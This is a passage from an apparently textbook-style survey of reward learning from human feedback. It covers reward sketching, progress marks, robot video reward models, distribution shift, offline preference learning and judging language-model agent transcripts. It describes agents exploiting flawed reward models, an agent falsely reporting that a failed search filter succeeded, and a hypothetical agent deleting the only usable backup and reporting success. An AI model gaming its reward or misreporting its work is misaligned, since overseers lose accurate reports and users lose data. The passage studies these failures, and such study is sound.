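a_i · [p(t₂) − p(t₁)].

The term b_i cancels, and the sign of the difference does not depend on a_i. A program can therefore learn which moment was better without knowing how hard the job was or how generous the teacher is. *Pref-GUIDE* used the same idea when it compared live ratings only within 5-second windows. However, these judgments do not show which of two episodes was better.

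### Drawing a curve under the video

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to draw a curve of a robot's progress, a method the researchers call reward sketching. The annotator moves a cursor along the video, and the interface shows the frame at that point. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to completing the task, and a green band at the top is reserved for frames in which it has succeeded. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

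Annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but often differed in the overall scale of their curves. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on the order of the frames instead of the exact heights. Let s(x) be the height of the curve at frame x and r(x) the reward model's prediction. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame x_q than at frame x_t of the same episode, the loss is

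L_rank = max(0, r(x_t) − r(x_q) + 0.1).

This loss falls to zero once the model scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher. For example, an annotator might draw the curve for the cup episode at 0.6 just before the slip and 0.2 just after. If the half-trained model predicts 0.50 and 0.55, the loss is 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.15. Annotated values of 0.45 and 0.15 would give the same loss, but 0.30 and 0.15 would give none because they differ by less than 0.2. The method therefore still depends somewhat on the annotator's scale.

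Order within episodes could also leave the best moment of a failed run with the same score as a success. A second loss prevents this:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85,

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85.

In any episode, a frame that shows a completed task must score at least 0.9, and any other frame must score at most 0.7. The total loss is L_rank + 10 · L_success.

### Scoring old logs for a new task

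By then the laboratory had stored over 400 hours of robot experience. Some came from people operating the robot remotely, some from learned policies, and some from a script that moved the gripper to random places. Once the reward model is trained, the program can use it to add a reward to every stored step, including steps from runs recorded for other tasks:

(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) → (x_t, a_t, r(x_t), x_{t+1}).

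For a task of stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched 1,201 episodes, while the dataset held about 37,900. The program then trained a policy offline, using only the stored data. It drew a quarter of each batch from the stacking task and the rest from the whole dataset. Offline training has its own risks when the new policy departs from the stored behaviour.

Cabi and colleagues tested the policies on a real arm, from 10 starting positions in each condition:

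| Data used to train the policy | Lifting, familiar objects | Lifting, unseen objects | Stacking, familiar objects | Stacking, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Everything except the random movements | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Episodes of the same task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With so few starting positions, a gap of 10 points may reflect a single attempt. The last row is still striking because policies trained only on the most relevant episodes almost never worked. The other recordings could not have contributed to the task without a reward model to score them. A third policy, for lifting a cloth, succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

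The first reward models often gave high rewards to behaviour nobody wanted, and the policies learned to exploit these errors, which the researchers call "delusions". A person then sketched rewards for some of the episodes where this happened, and the program retrained the reward model and the policy. Each task usually needed two or three such rounds. So although each policy trained offline, the researchers still had to run it on the robot to find the reward model's errors.

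In another experiment, people kept adding curves while a robot learned to insert a USB key. They started with 100 annotated demonstrations and added about 65 more curves during training. The robot's success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours.

Cabi and colleagues note that progress curves do not suit some tasks. A walking robot returns to nearly the same pose with every stride, so the curve would have no obvious shape. It is also hard to sketch a curve for a task in which the right speed varies.

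### Marking progress and regression

The Interactive Agents Team asked for less detailed feedback than a curve. Its agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, carries them out or answers. The agents first learned to be solvers by imitating people, then played with human setters in five-minute episodes.

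Raters watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint, along with the dialogue, and could move back and forth through them. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and knocking over other objects earned a negative one.

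Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, which contained roughly 30,000 hours of recorded play. That is about 14 marks per episode. The recordings included pairs of people playing together and sessions in which a second person took control when the agent was failing. Most episodes had only one rater, so the marks provide little information about how often raters disagreed.

### The inter-temporal loss

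The team's reward model learns a utility U(x_≤t), which scores everything that has happened in an episode up to time t. Take two moments, t₁ and a later t₂, with utilities U₁ and U₂. A positive mark between them means that the rater prefers the situation at t₂. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to two moments instead of two clips:

P(t₂ preferred) = σ(U₂ − U₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

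Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's judgment gives the loss for each pair of moments:

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) |
| Only negative | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) |
| None | C · (U₂ − U₁)² |
| Both kinds | The program skips the pair |

The constant C sets how strongly unmarked pairs are pushed towards equal utility. Together, these terms favour a utility that stays flat between marks, steps up at each positive mark and steps down at each negative one. The team calls this inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling.

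This standard form matches the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives the loss for a positive mark as log σ(U₁ − U₂), with no minus sign and the two utilities swapped. Minimising this would still raise U₂ above U₁, but the loss would have no lower limit, and training would push hardest on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If U₂ is 2 higher than U₁, the slope of the standard loss is 0.12 in size and the slope of the printed loss is 0.88. If U₂ is 2 lower, these values swap. The printed equation is presumably a notation mistake, so an implementation should follow the appendix.

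### When a late mark does no harm

Suppose a rater places a negative mark on the cup recording at 8.5 seconds, half a second after the slip. Take the moments at 7.0 and 9.0 seconds. The mark falls between them whether it is at 8.0 or 8.5, so in both cases the loss is

−log σ(U(7.0) − U(9.0)).

The late mark doesn't affect this pair, but it matters if one moment in a pair falls in the half second between the slip and the mark. For example, the program learns that things got worse between 8.2 and 9.0 seconds because the mark falls between them, although the cup had already slipped by 8.2. It also treats 7.0 and 8.3 seconds as equally good because no mark separates them, although the cup slipped in between.

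Across all pairs of the episode's 120 steps, the late mark produces 85 × 35 = 2,975 negative pairs. Of these, 2,800 have the slip between them and 175, or 6%, do not. Another 400 pairs have the slip between them but not the mark. The error rate is higher for steps close together. Among pairs exactly one second apart, half of those that the late mark separates are wrong.

Late marks are most harmful when good and bad events follow each other quickly. Suppose the cup slips at 8.0 seconds and the arm catches it at 8.3, but the rater's negative and positive marks land at 8.5 and 8.8. The situation improved between 8.2 and 8.6 seconds, but the only mark in that interval is negative, so the program learns that it got worse. With 14 marks in five minutes, marks are about 21 seconds apart on average, so this should be uncommon unless the marks cluster.

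### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried a simpler approach, in which the model predicted at each time step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. They used these predictions as rewards of 1, −1 and 0. Agents trained this way did better than those that only imitated people, but significantly worse than those trained with the inter-temporal model.

The paper does not explain the difference, though timing may be part of it. A model that predicts marks step by step has to learn to give no mark to the slip at step 80 but to give one at step 85. It also has to predict which of several reasonable moments a rater would choose. The inter-temporal loss depends much less on these details of timing.

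### Reward as a change in utility

To train the agent, the program gives it the change in utility at each step:

r_t = U(x_≤t+1) − U(x_≤t).

Over an episode, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. This removes most of the incentive to repeat a praised action. If the agent puts the duck down and picks it up again, the utility falls and then rises by the same amount, so the agent gains nothing. But the utility depends on the whole history, so this holds only if the model assigns the same utility after the second pick-up as after the first.

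The marks don't record the size of a gain or setback, so dropping a sponge counts the same as smashing a vase. The Interactive Agents Team warns that raters may also focus on local events that are easy to judge, which could make agents short-sighted. An agent might avoid a step that raters often mark as a regression, such as moving a box out of the way, even when that is the only way to get to the duck.

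In the cup episode, raters would probably not mark the weak grip, and the loss for unmarked pairs would then discourage the model from lowering the utility there. Reinforcement learning would again have to trace the slip back to the grip, but with the team's discount factor of 0.96, only about 20% of the penalty would remain at step 40.

### Replaying recorded instructions

The agent needs new attempts to learn from, but reinforcement learning takes too many for people to take part in each one. The team's solution, called setter-replay, was to reuse old recordings. The program recreates the starting layout of a recorded episode and replays the human setter's actions step by step while the agent acts freely. The reward model then scores the new attempt.

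A replayed setter cannot react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter means, it gets no answer unless one happens to come next in the recording. The original setters also timed their instructions by watching the original solver, so in a replay the next instruction may come before the agent has finished the last one. The method also needs a simulator that can recreate the room, because in a physical laboratory someone would have to put the furniture back by hand.

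The team tried replacing the recordings with a second agent trained to imitate human setters. Solvers trained with this agent did as well in live tests as those trained with the recordings, but worse on a set of deliberately difficult instructions.

### Live evaluation

In the final test, people gave agents an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. Agents trained with both imitation and the reward model succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than agents trained by imitation alone. The paper reports this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others. Rounding could explain the difference, since 89% is 92.7% of a human rate of 96%.

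The agents improved more at moving and handling objects than at answering questions. For comparison, the team trained other agents on rewards that programmers had written for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from real people, so learning from human judgments was worth the effort. The team also repeated the process on one task, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes and trained an agent, then collected and marked another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained a second. The second agent was better than the first and scored higher than people did.

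These are strong results for marks as a source of reward, but they do not show that marks work better than comparisons of whole episodes. The team did not test such comparisons, which it expected to be difficult based on its own experience.

### General reward models for robot video

Cabi and colleagues needed new curves for every task. More recent work trains one reward model to judge many tasks and robots from a video and a written instruction. The reward model usually starts as a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses such models to generate rewards while a robot trains. People give these models far less detail than they gave with curves or marks, and programs supply the rest.

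In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). About 16% of the 45,072 training examples had human scores, which came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. Nearly all the rest came from demonstrations, which were assumed to be perfect and automatically scored 5.

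Since the demonstrations contained no failures, the researchers made some from the successful videos, either by stopping a video early or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or as a failure to clean the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The Interactive Agents Team had similarly made extra failures by giving an episode another episode's instruction.

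When the smaller of two models was trained without the extra examples, its average error on the 1-to-5 scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But its error on the RoboArena episodes, which include real failures, hardly changed. The failures in the rest of the test were artificial and of the same kinds as those in the extra examples, so the overall gain partly reflects training on material that resembles the test.

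### How far the scores agree with people

The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 over 2,831 test episodes, the lowest of 22 models. One person had checked each test label. The checker saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, and could only accept or reject the example. Discarding the rejected examples may have removed some of the cases that are hardest to judge, and a persuasive explanation could have led checkers to accept a doubtful score.

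GPT-5 mini also helped to create the artificial failures. It came second in the test, ahead of the larger GPT-5, but fell to fifth on the RoboArena episodes. The overall ranking may therefore favour it. Nobody gave the test videos a second independent score, so we can't tell how much of a model's error is disagreement that would also arise between two people.

A more direct test used a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with three sources of reward, then gave each resulting policy 20 attempts per task:

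| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that a person's judgments did, though on the monkey task it led to 10 successes, compared with 15 using the person's judgments. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, made errors that a person would easily notice. It gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When asked to describe the video in which the drawer stayed shut, it reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model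 filled in a typical sequence of events instead of following the video.

Accuracy also varies with the setting. RoboReward's average error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

### Progress without human curves

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, returned to scoring every frame, as Cabi and colleagues had done, but without asking anyone to draw a curve. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the program simply sets progress at frame t to

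p_t = t / T.

A cup demonstration that lasts 12 seconds would have progress of 0.33 at 4 seconds and 0.67 at 8 seconds, whatever happened at those moments. If the arm paused for three seconds, the progress value would keep rising, whereas a person drawing a curve would leave it flat during the pause.

This formula makes no sense for a failed run, so *Robometer* also learns from automatically created comparisons between videos. It ranks a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same instruction, a video of the right task above one of another task, and a video playing forwards above one that partly rewinds. Whole episodes can be used here because the program compares them only when it already has a reason to rank one higher, so no teacher has to compare different tasks. The training data held over a million runs, many of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot.

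The researchers tested the model on 976 new runs from three institutions. One test measured whether predicted progress rose steadily over time in successful videos. *Robometer*'s correlation with time was 0.94, but a clock would score a perfect 1. The more useful test was whether the model could rank failed, imperfect and successful runs of the same task. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one:

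| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of runs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| *Robometer*, progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.50 |

(The paper reports 0.66 for the full model in its text and 0.64 in its table.) From progress labels alone, the model learned to recognise the normal course of a demonstration, but not to tell a good run from a bad one. Most of that ability came from the comparisons, and real failures added to it.

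On a real robot, training with *Robometer* raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. Training with another model, RoboReward, reached 55%, and RoboReward often gave top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object. People only had to reset the scene. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, and this comparison did not include a person giving the rewards.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss rare or subtle failures and has trouble retaining information about key events in long tasks. They train it on eight frames per video. For the whole cup episode, those frames would be about 1.7 seconds apart, so a quick slip and recovery could fall between them. When they used the model to detect failures in 100 runs, it did worst on folding a towel. A rewound video is also a poor substitute for some real failures, since a cup that slips does not move like a pick-up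 in reverse.

The model also has no direct information about contact forces or grasp stability, so it may not detect a failure caused by them until it becomes visible. The weak grip at step 40 would probably look like ordinary progress. If a cup held too loosely happened to stay in place, the demonstration would enter the training data as a complete success, with progress rising steadily throughout.

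## Training on recordings made by an older policy

Suppose teachers have judged 1,000 recordings of the cup arm, all made when it moved slowly. A program trains a reward model on these judgments and then uses it to train the arm. Eventually the arm swings the cup round corners faster than in any of the recordings. The reward model still scores every step, but its scores for these faster swings are unreliable because no teacher has judged anything like them.

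Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*. Every policy visits some states and actions often and others rarely or never. The stored judgments cover the states and actions the old policy visited, but training needs accurate rewards for the ones the new policy visits. The virtual dog study suggests that teachers' standards can also change as an agent improves, but distribution shift would be a problem even if every stored judgment were still right.

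### Why wrong guesses attract the agent

The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour whose reward the model has overestimated. The reward model's errors therefore do not cancel out, even if its predictions are too low as often as they are too high.

Suppose the arm can carry the cup in three ways. Individual judgments of the same behaviour vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error of an average of n judgments is 1/√n:

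| Behaviour | True value | Judgments | Standard error | True value minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow carry | 0.6 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Medium carry | 0.5 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Fast carry | 0.3 | 10 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

The fast carry is the worst, but its estimate will be above 0.6 about one time in six. The arm may then switch to it and keep using it until someone judges more fast runs.

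If the program subtracts one standard error from each estimate, the slow carry typically scores 0.55. The fast carry beats that only if its original estimate is above 0.87, which happens about 4% of the time. Allowing for mistakes about the medium carry as well, the program chooses the slow carry about 68% of the time without the subtraction and 88% with it.

A real agent has far more than three options. With 20 fast carries, each worth 0.3 and judged 10 times, at least one estimate would be above 0.6 about 98% of the time, if the errors are independent. Subtracting one standard error would still leave a fast carry ahead of the slow one about half the time, and subtracting two would reduce that to about 8%. The penalty therefore needs to be larger when the agent can search through more behaviours.

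### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when feedback stops. For each game, their agents first imitated three to nine recorded episodes of expert play. The agents then practised while a teacher compared clips of their play, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps. In most experiments, the teacher was a program with access to the game's score.

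Agents trained this way did better than imitation alone in seven or eight of the nine games (the paper gives both counts). The demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely scores by accident. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, presumably because clips of a beginner contained almost nothing worth preferring. Demonstrations put skilled play into the recordings from the start. But in the racing game Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, the demonstrations made the agents worse. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mathematically analyses a similar method, in which stored demonstrations guide the later choice of comparisons.

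Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Scores did not improve significantly in any game, even though the reward model was already fully trained, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

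The reward model's later failure in Christiano and colleagues' earlier test was less surprising, because all the comparisons came from the start of training. The frozen Atari models had learned from every stage of an agent's development, from its first attempts to skilled play, but a new agent could still reach situations that the first one had not. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When the feedback continued, agents sometimes exploited the reward model for a while, but the teacher then saw clips of the new behaviour and rated it lower.

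### Recording the current policy and asking again

The most direct remedy is to record the new policy and have teachers judge the recordings. In the cup example, 90 more judgments of the fast carry would reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.10, and the estimate would then exceed 0.6 only about once in 740 times. Unlike a penalty, new judgments also show whether the new behaviour is good.

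This doesn't require live feedback. When people supplied the Atari comparisons, they labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between sessions. But each round takes the teachers' time, and a physical robot has to carry out the doubtful behaviour before anyone can judge it, so it may break things. The robot arm trained from reward sketches needed two or three such rounds per task.

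Fresh judgments do not help if teachers reward the wrong behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score does not penalise deaths, people marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and this preference trapped some agents in repetitive behaviour.

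### Choosing which recordings to show

Teachers can judge only a small part of what an agent does, so a program might show them the clips for which its predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues' method chooses pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree. Ibarz and colleagues tried it and found it no better than choosing at random.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a simple navigation task, they found that the selected clips often showed places the current policy no longer visited. Judgments of these clips may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent's next decisions. For example, the cup arm's reward models might differ most in how they score a clumsy movement that the arm stopped making weeks ago.

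Their remedy is to choose clips at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10, and to draw half of the agent's own training data from the same trajectories. The method also cuts the judged clips into shorter training examples. With the same number of comparisons, it clearly outperformed two earlier methods on six simulated movement tasks. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the comparisons came from the agent's whole history instead. On some tasks the agents stopped improving once feedback ended, probably because a reward model trained on recent behaviour also goes out of date. A program supplied all the judgments, so the study did not test whether people would find these clips harder to compare because they look more alike.

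### Learning from stored recordings alone

Sometimes nobody can run the agent again because the robot is unavailable or the task is dangerous. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) developed a method for this case in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Like reward sketching, it scores stored steps and trains a policy offline, but the teacher compares pairs of stored clips instead of drawing curves.

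The recordings do not have to show the whole task. In one dataset, a simulated robot travelled between random points in an open area and never completed a circuit. The program learned from a person's comparisons to prefer anticlockwise movement, and offline training joined pieces of different trips into a continuous orbit. In a pilot study, all six participants successfully taught this behaviour.

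In this setting, choosing pairs by disagreement worked better than choosing at random in both mazes but worse in a traffic simulation. The policy had not yet moved away from the recordings, so questions about old clips were not wasted. Later methods choose questions more directly by how the answers would affect the policy. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several value functions, which predict long-term reward, and selects the pair of clips whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. If one function values the clips at 8 and 5 and another at 4 and 6, the differences are +3 and −2, so the disagreement is 5. With only 10 comparisons per task, the full method had the highest score on eight of ten simulated robot tasks.

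*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead shows teachers trajectories simulated by a model trained on the recordings. This lets teachers judge unrecorded behaviour without running the robot. To limit mistakes, the program avoids areas where the model is unreliable. But a model trained on recordings with no fast turns while carrying a cup might show the cup staying upright in such a turn, and the teacher would approve of something that could not happen.

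### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

Most offline training methods discourage actions that lead away from the recorded data. This limits the damage a bad guess can do, but it also rules out improvements that no recording shows. If the arm has only carried cups slowly, it will probably keep doing so, even if teachers would prefer it to go faster.

Staying close to good recordings can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are useless. Shin and colleagues replaced all the rewards in standard test datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average, and trained policies as usual:

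| Dataset | True rewards | Constant rewards | Zero rewards | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium-quality runs | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Running robot, medium-quality runs | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Medium maze, trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

With zero rewards, their training method imitates the recordings. This works well for the robots, whose recordings already show roughly the right behaviour, but not for the maze, where the program needs a reward to learn which goal matters.

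Imitation doesn't explain everything, though. In tests with about 16,000 agents, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on zero, random or even negated rewards could outperform both imitation and the policy that made the recordings. Their explanation is that a recording of the hopping robot ends when the robot falls. The program doesn't know what happens next and assumes the worst, so it learns to avoid falling whatever the rewards are. In effect, it solves

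maximise the stored reward, subject to staying within the recorded data.

If every policy that meets this condition is good, the reward hardly matters. A robot arm that handles cups could benefit in the same way if operators stopped each recording when the cup slipped.

Wrong rewards did more harm when the recordings came from several policies of different quality, because the learner then had many ways to stay within the data. When all recordings had the same length, training with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased in a harmful direction. If the recordings contained only weak grips, a cautious offline learner could not learn to use a firm one, even with a perfect reward model.

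A good result on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the program learned anything from its teachers. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. Yang and colleagues did this:

| Simulated task | Best result with zero, random or negated rewards | Result with 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a coffee cup | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 78.5 |
| Pushing an object | 57.5 | 59.1 |
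| Soccer | 44.0 | 45.4 |

The comparisons clearly helped on the first two tasks but made almost no difference on the soccer task, where the wrong reward that performed best was the exact opposite of the true reward.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Subtracting a standard error is easy when we know how many times people have judged each behaviour. A neural network has no such count, so programs usually estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several models.

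Yang and colleagues apply the penalty through the discount factor. Where their value functions disagree most, they use a smaller factor, preferably 0.7 to 0.8. If an uncertain action seems to lead to 10 points of later reward, a factor of 0.7 reduces them to 7. This penalizes the action only if the expected later reward is positive. If it were −10, the same factor would raise it to −7 and make the uncertain action look better.

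With randomly chosen comparisons, this penalty raised the score on a bin-picking task from 32 to 72. A different penalty raised it to 53 but lowered the score on closing a tap from 58 to 46. Neither penalty helped with inserting a peg, since a penalty makes the program more cautious but can't supply missing judgments. Adding the better method of choosing comparisons raised the score on that task to 79.

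The penalty may make the program reject good behaviour that few people have judged. If the fast carry were truly worth 0.7, it would be the best option, and the program would choose it about 60% of the time without a penalty but about 30% of the time with a penalty of one standard error.

Penalties also miss errors that all the judgments share, because several reward models trained on these labels would probably agree. For example, the judges might all praise a weak grip because the video doesn't show that it is weak.

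### When old recordings are enough

For an idealised version of their method, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Without constants and logarithms, it has the form

shortfall ≤ √(C/N) + √(D/K),

where N is the amount of recorded data, K is the number of comparisons, and D reflects how complicated the reward could be. C measures how poorly the recordings cover what the program needs to evaluate. Four times as many comparisons would halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also proves a performance guarantee for a cautious method that learns from stored comparisons.

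So old recordings can be enough to teach the cup arm which of its recorded routes people prefer, or to combine a good pick-up from one run with a good delivery from another, but not to teach it to carry cups at twice the recorded speed.

It also helps to know which policy made each recording. Suppose an old policy grips a cup firmly but drops it later through a clumsy turn. A program that assumes the policy was skilled may attribute the drop to the grip or to bad luck. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, take the policy into account when they interpret a comparison. They tested their method on six simulated tasks with automatic labels, then added recordings from policies that succeeded only 20% or 50% of the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, adding these recordings lowered the method's average success rate from 72% to 66%, and that of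 a similar method that ignored the policy from 51% to 40%. A laboratory that keeps its old policies can store the policy's version number with each recording with almost no extra effort.

Before relying on old judgments, a researcher can record a few runs of the new policy and have someone judge them. Suppose the reward model predicts that 90% of the cup arm's new runs are good, but a teacher approves only 12 of 20. If the prediction were right, a result that bad would occur less than once in 2,000 checks, so the arm needs fresh feedback.

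## Reviewing recordings of language-model agents

When a language-model agent browses the web, writes code or operates a computer, the recording of its work is mostly a text transcript of messages, tool calls and outputs. A web agent's transcript may also include a screenshot for each step, and many transcripts contain the agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought.

In a recording of a language-model agent, the teacher can read the exact action, which the cup video did not show. Temporal alignment is also easy, because a comment can refer to a step by its number. But the teacher usually can't see the files, servers and people that the actions affect.

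### A step that reads well

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space on a server while keeping the latest usable backup:

| Step | Action | Output | State of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the backup folder | monday.tar, 40 GB; tuesday.tar, 40 GB | Tuesday's file is damaged |
| 2 | Delete monday.tar | No error | No usable backup remains |
| 3 | Check the free space | 40 GB more than before | Unchanged |
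| 4 | Report that it freed 40 GB and kept the latest backup | None | Unchanged |

The backup program crashed on Tuesday and left a file of normal size that nobody can open. The transcript contains everything except the last column. Before step 2, the agent writes that Tuesday's backup is newer, so Monday's can be deleted. This sounds sensible, and most teachers would probably approve all four steps.

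The agent should have tested Tuesday's file before deleting Monday's. An experienced teacher might notice the missing test, but the transcript would look the same whether or not the file was sound. The teacher needs access to the server to find out whether the omission mattered.

### Three labels for each run

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in office software. The experts saw the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website itself when the screenshots were not enough. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run, which gave 3,906 labels:

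- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects?
- Did it get stuck repeating actions that made no progress?

A second expert labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks. The two labels for success agreed 89.3% of the time. The experts judged about 42% of that agent's runs successful, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time, so the agreement is well above chance. It was measured for only one agent and one of the three questions.

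Lù and colleagues then compared automatic judges with the experts. Precision is the share of runs the judge called successful that the experts also called successful. Recall is the share of runs the experts called successful that the judge also called successful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the actions, reasoning and final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3, reading the same | 67.7% | 79.0% |
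| Llama 3.3, reading summaries of what changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. The rules produced fewer false reports of success but missed 44% of the real successes. One rule, for example, accepted only the exact name of a national park and rejected a full sentence containing it. These omissions also changed how the agents ranked. On WebArena, the rules gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts gave it a lower one (33.3% to 42.3%).

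Some model judges accepted the agent's own account. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run successful. In another, the user asked the agent to buy some cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

Judging side effects was much harder. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. All these judges used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores do not show how well current models would do.

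### Labels for single errors

A single label for a whole run does not show where the agent went wrong. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked four people with experience in software engineering and debugging to mark the errors in 148 transcripts. The agents were researching questions on the web or fixing software bugs. For each error, the annotators recorded the step, the category, the evidence, a description and the impact.

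They found 841 errors, or 5.7 per transcript. Of the 1,987 operations in the transcripts, 575 contained at least one error. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 transcripts.

But an error does not necessarily make a run fail. About 42% of the errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little impact. The researchers had given the coding agent extra restrictions, partly to provoke mistakes. In one case, an annotator marked an error because the agent printed more than the 500 characters it was allowed. A program that subtracted one point per error would penalize this as heavily as deleting the only usable backup. Weighting errors by their impact ratings would help, provided the annotator could see the impact.

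The researchers then asked eight language models to find the same errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55% for locating errors in the research transcripts and 24% in the coding transcripts. For identifying both the location and the category, it scored only 18% and 5%. Three models could not process the coding transcripts because they were too long, and scores generally fell as transcripts got longer. These models, too, date from May 2025 or earlier.

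### From verdicts to training

The simplest way to train an agent on verdicts is to have it imitate the runs that a judge calls successful. If the judge's precision is 70%, 30 of every 100 runs in that training set would be failures, probably including the backup run.

A program can also use the verdict as a reward. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each outcome with the group's. In one version,

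A = G − b,

where G is the run's outcome and b is the average outcome of the other runs. Suppose the other agents keep a usable backup 60% of the time, and a program checks this at the end. The run in the table then receives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and GRPO applies this number to every action and every token (a word or part of a word). It therefore discourages the harmless check of the free space as much as the deletion.

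If a teacher has labelled a step as bad, the program can penalise that step alone. Without such labels, it has to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome.

### Dividing credit among actions

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, developed a method called FACTOR that makes this estimate without human labels. The environment scores the final outcome, and the program estimates V(x_t), the outcome to expect given the transcript x_t up to step t. The credit for an action is the immediate reward plus the change in expectation:

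A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t).

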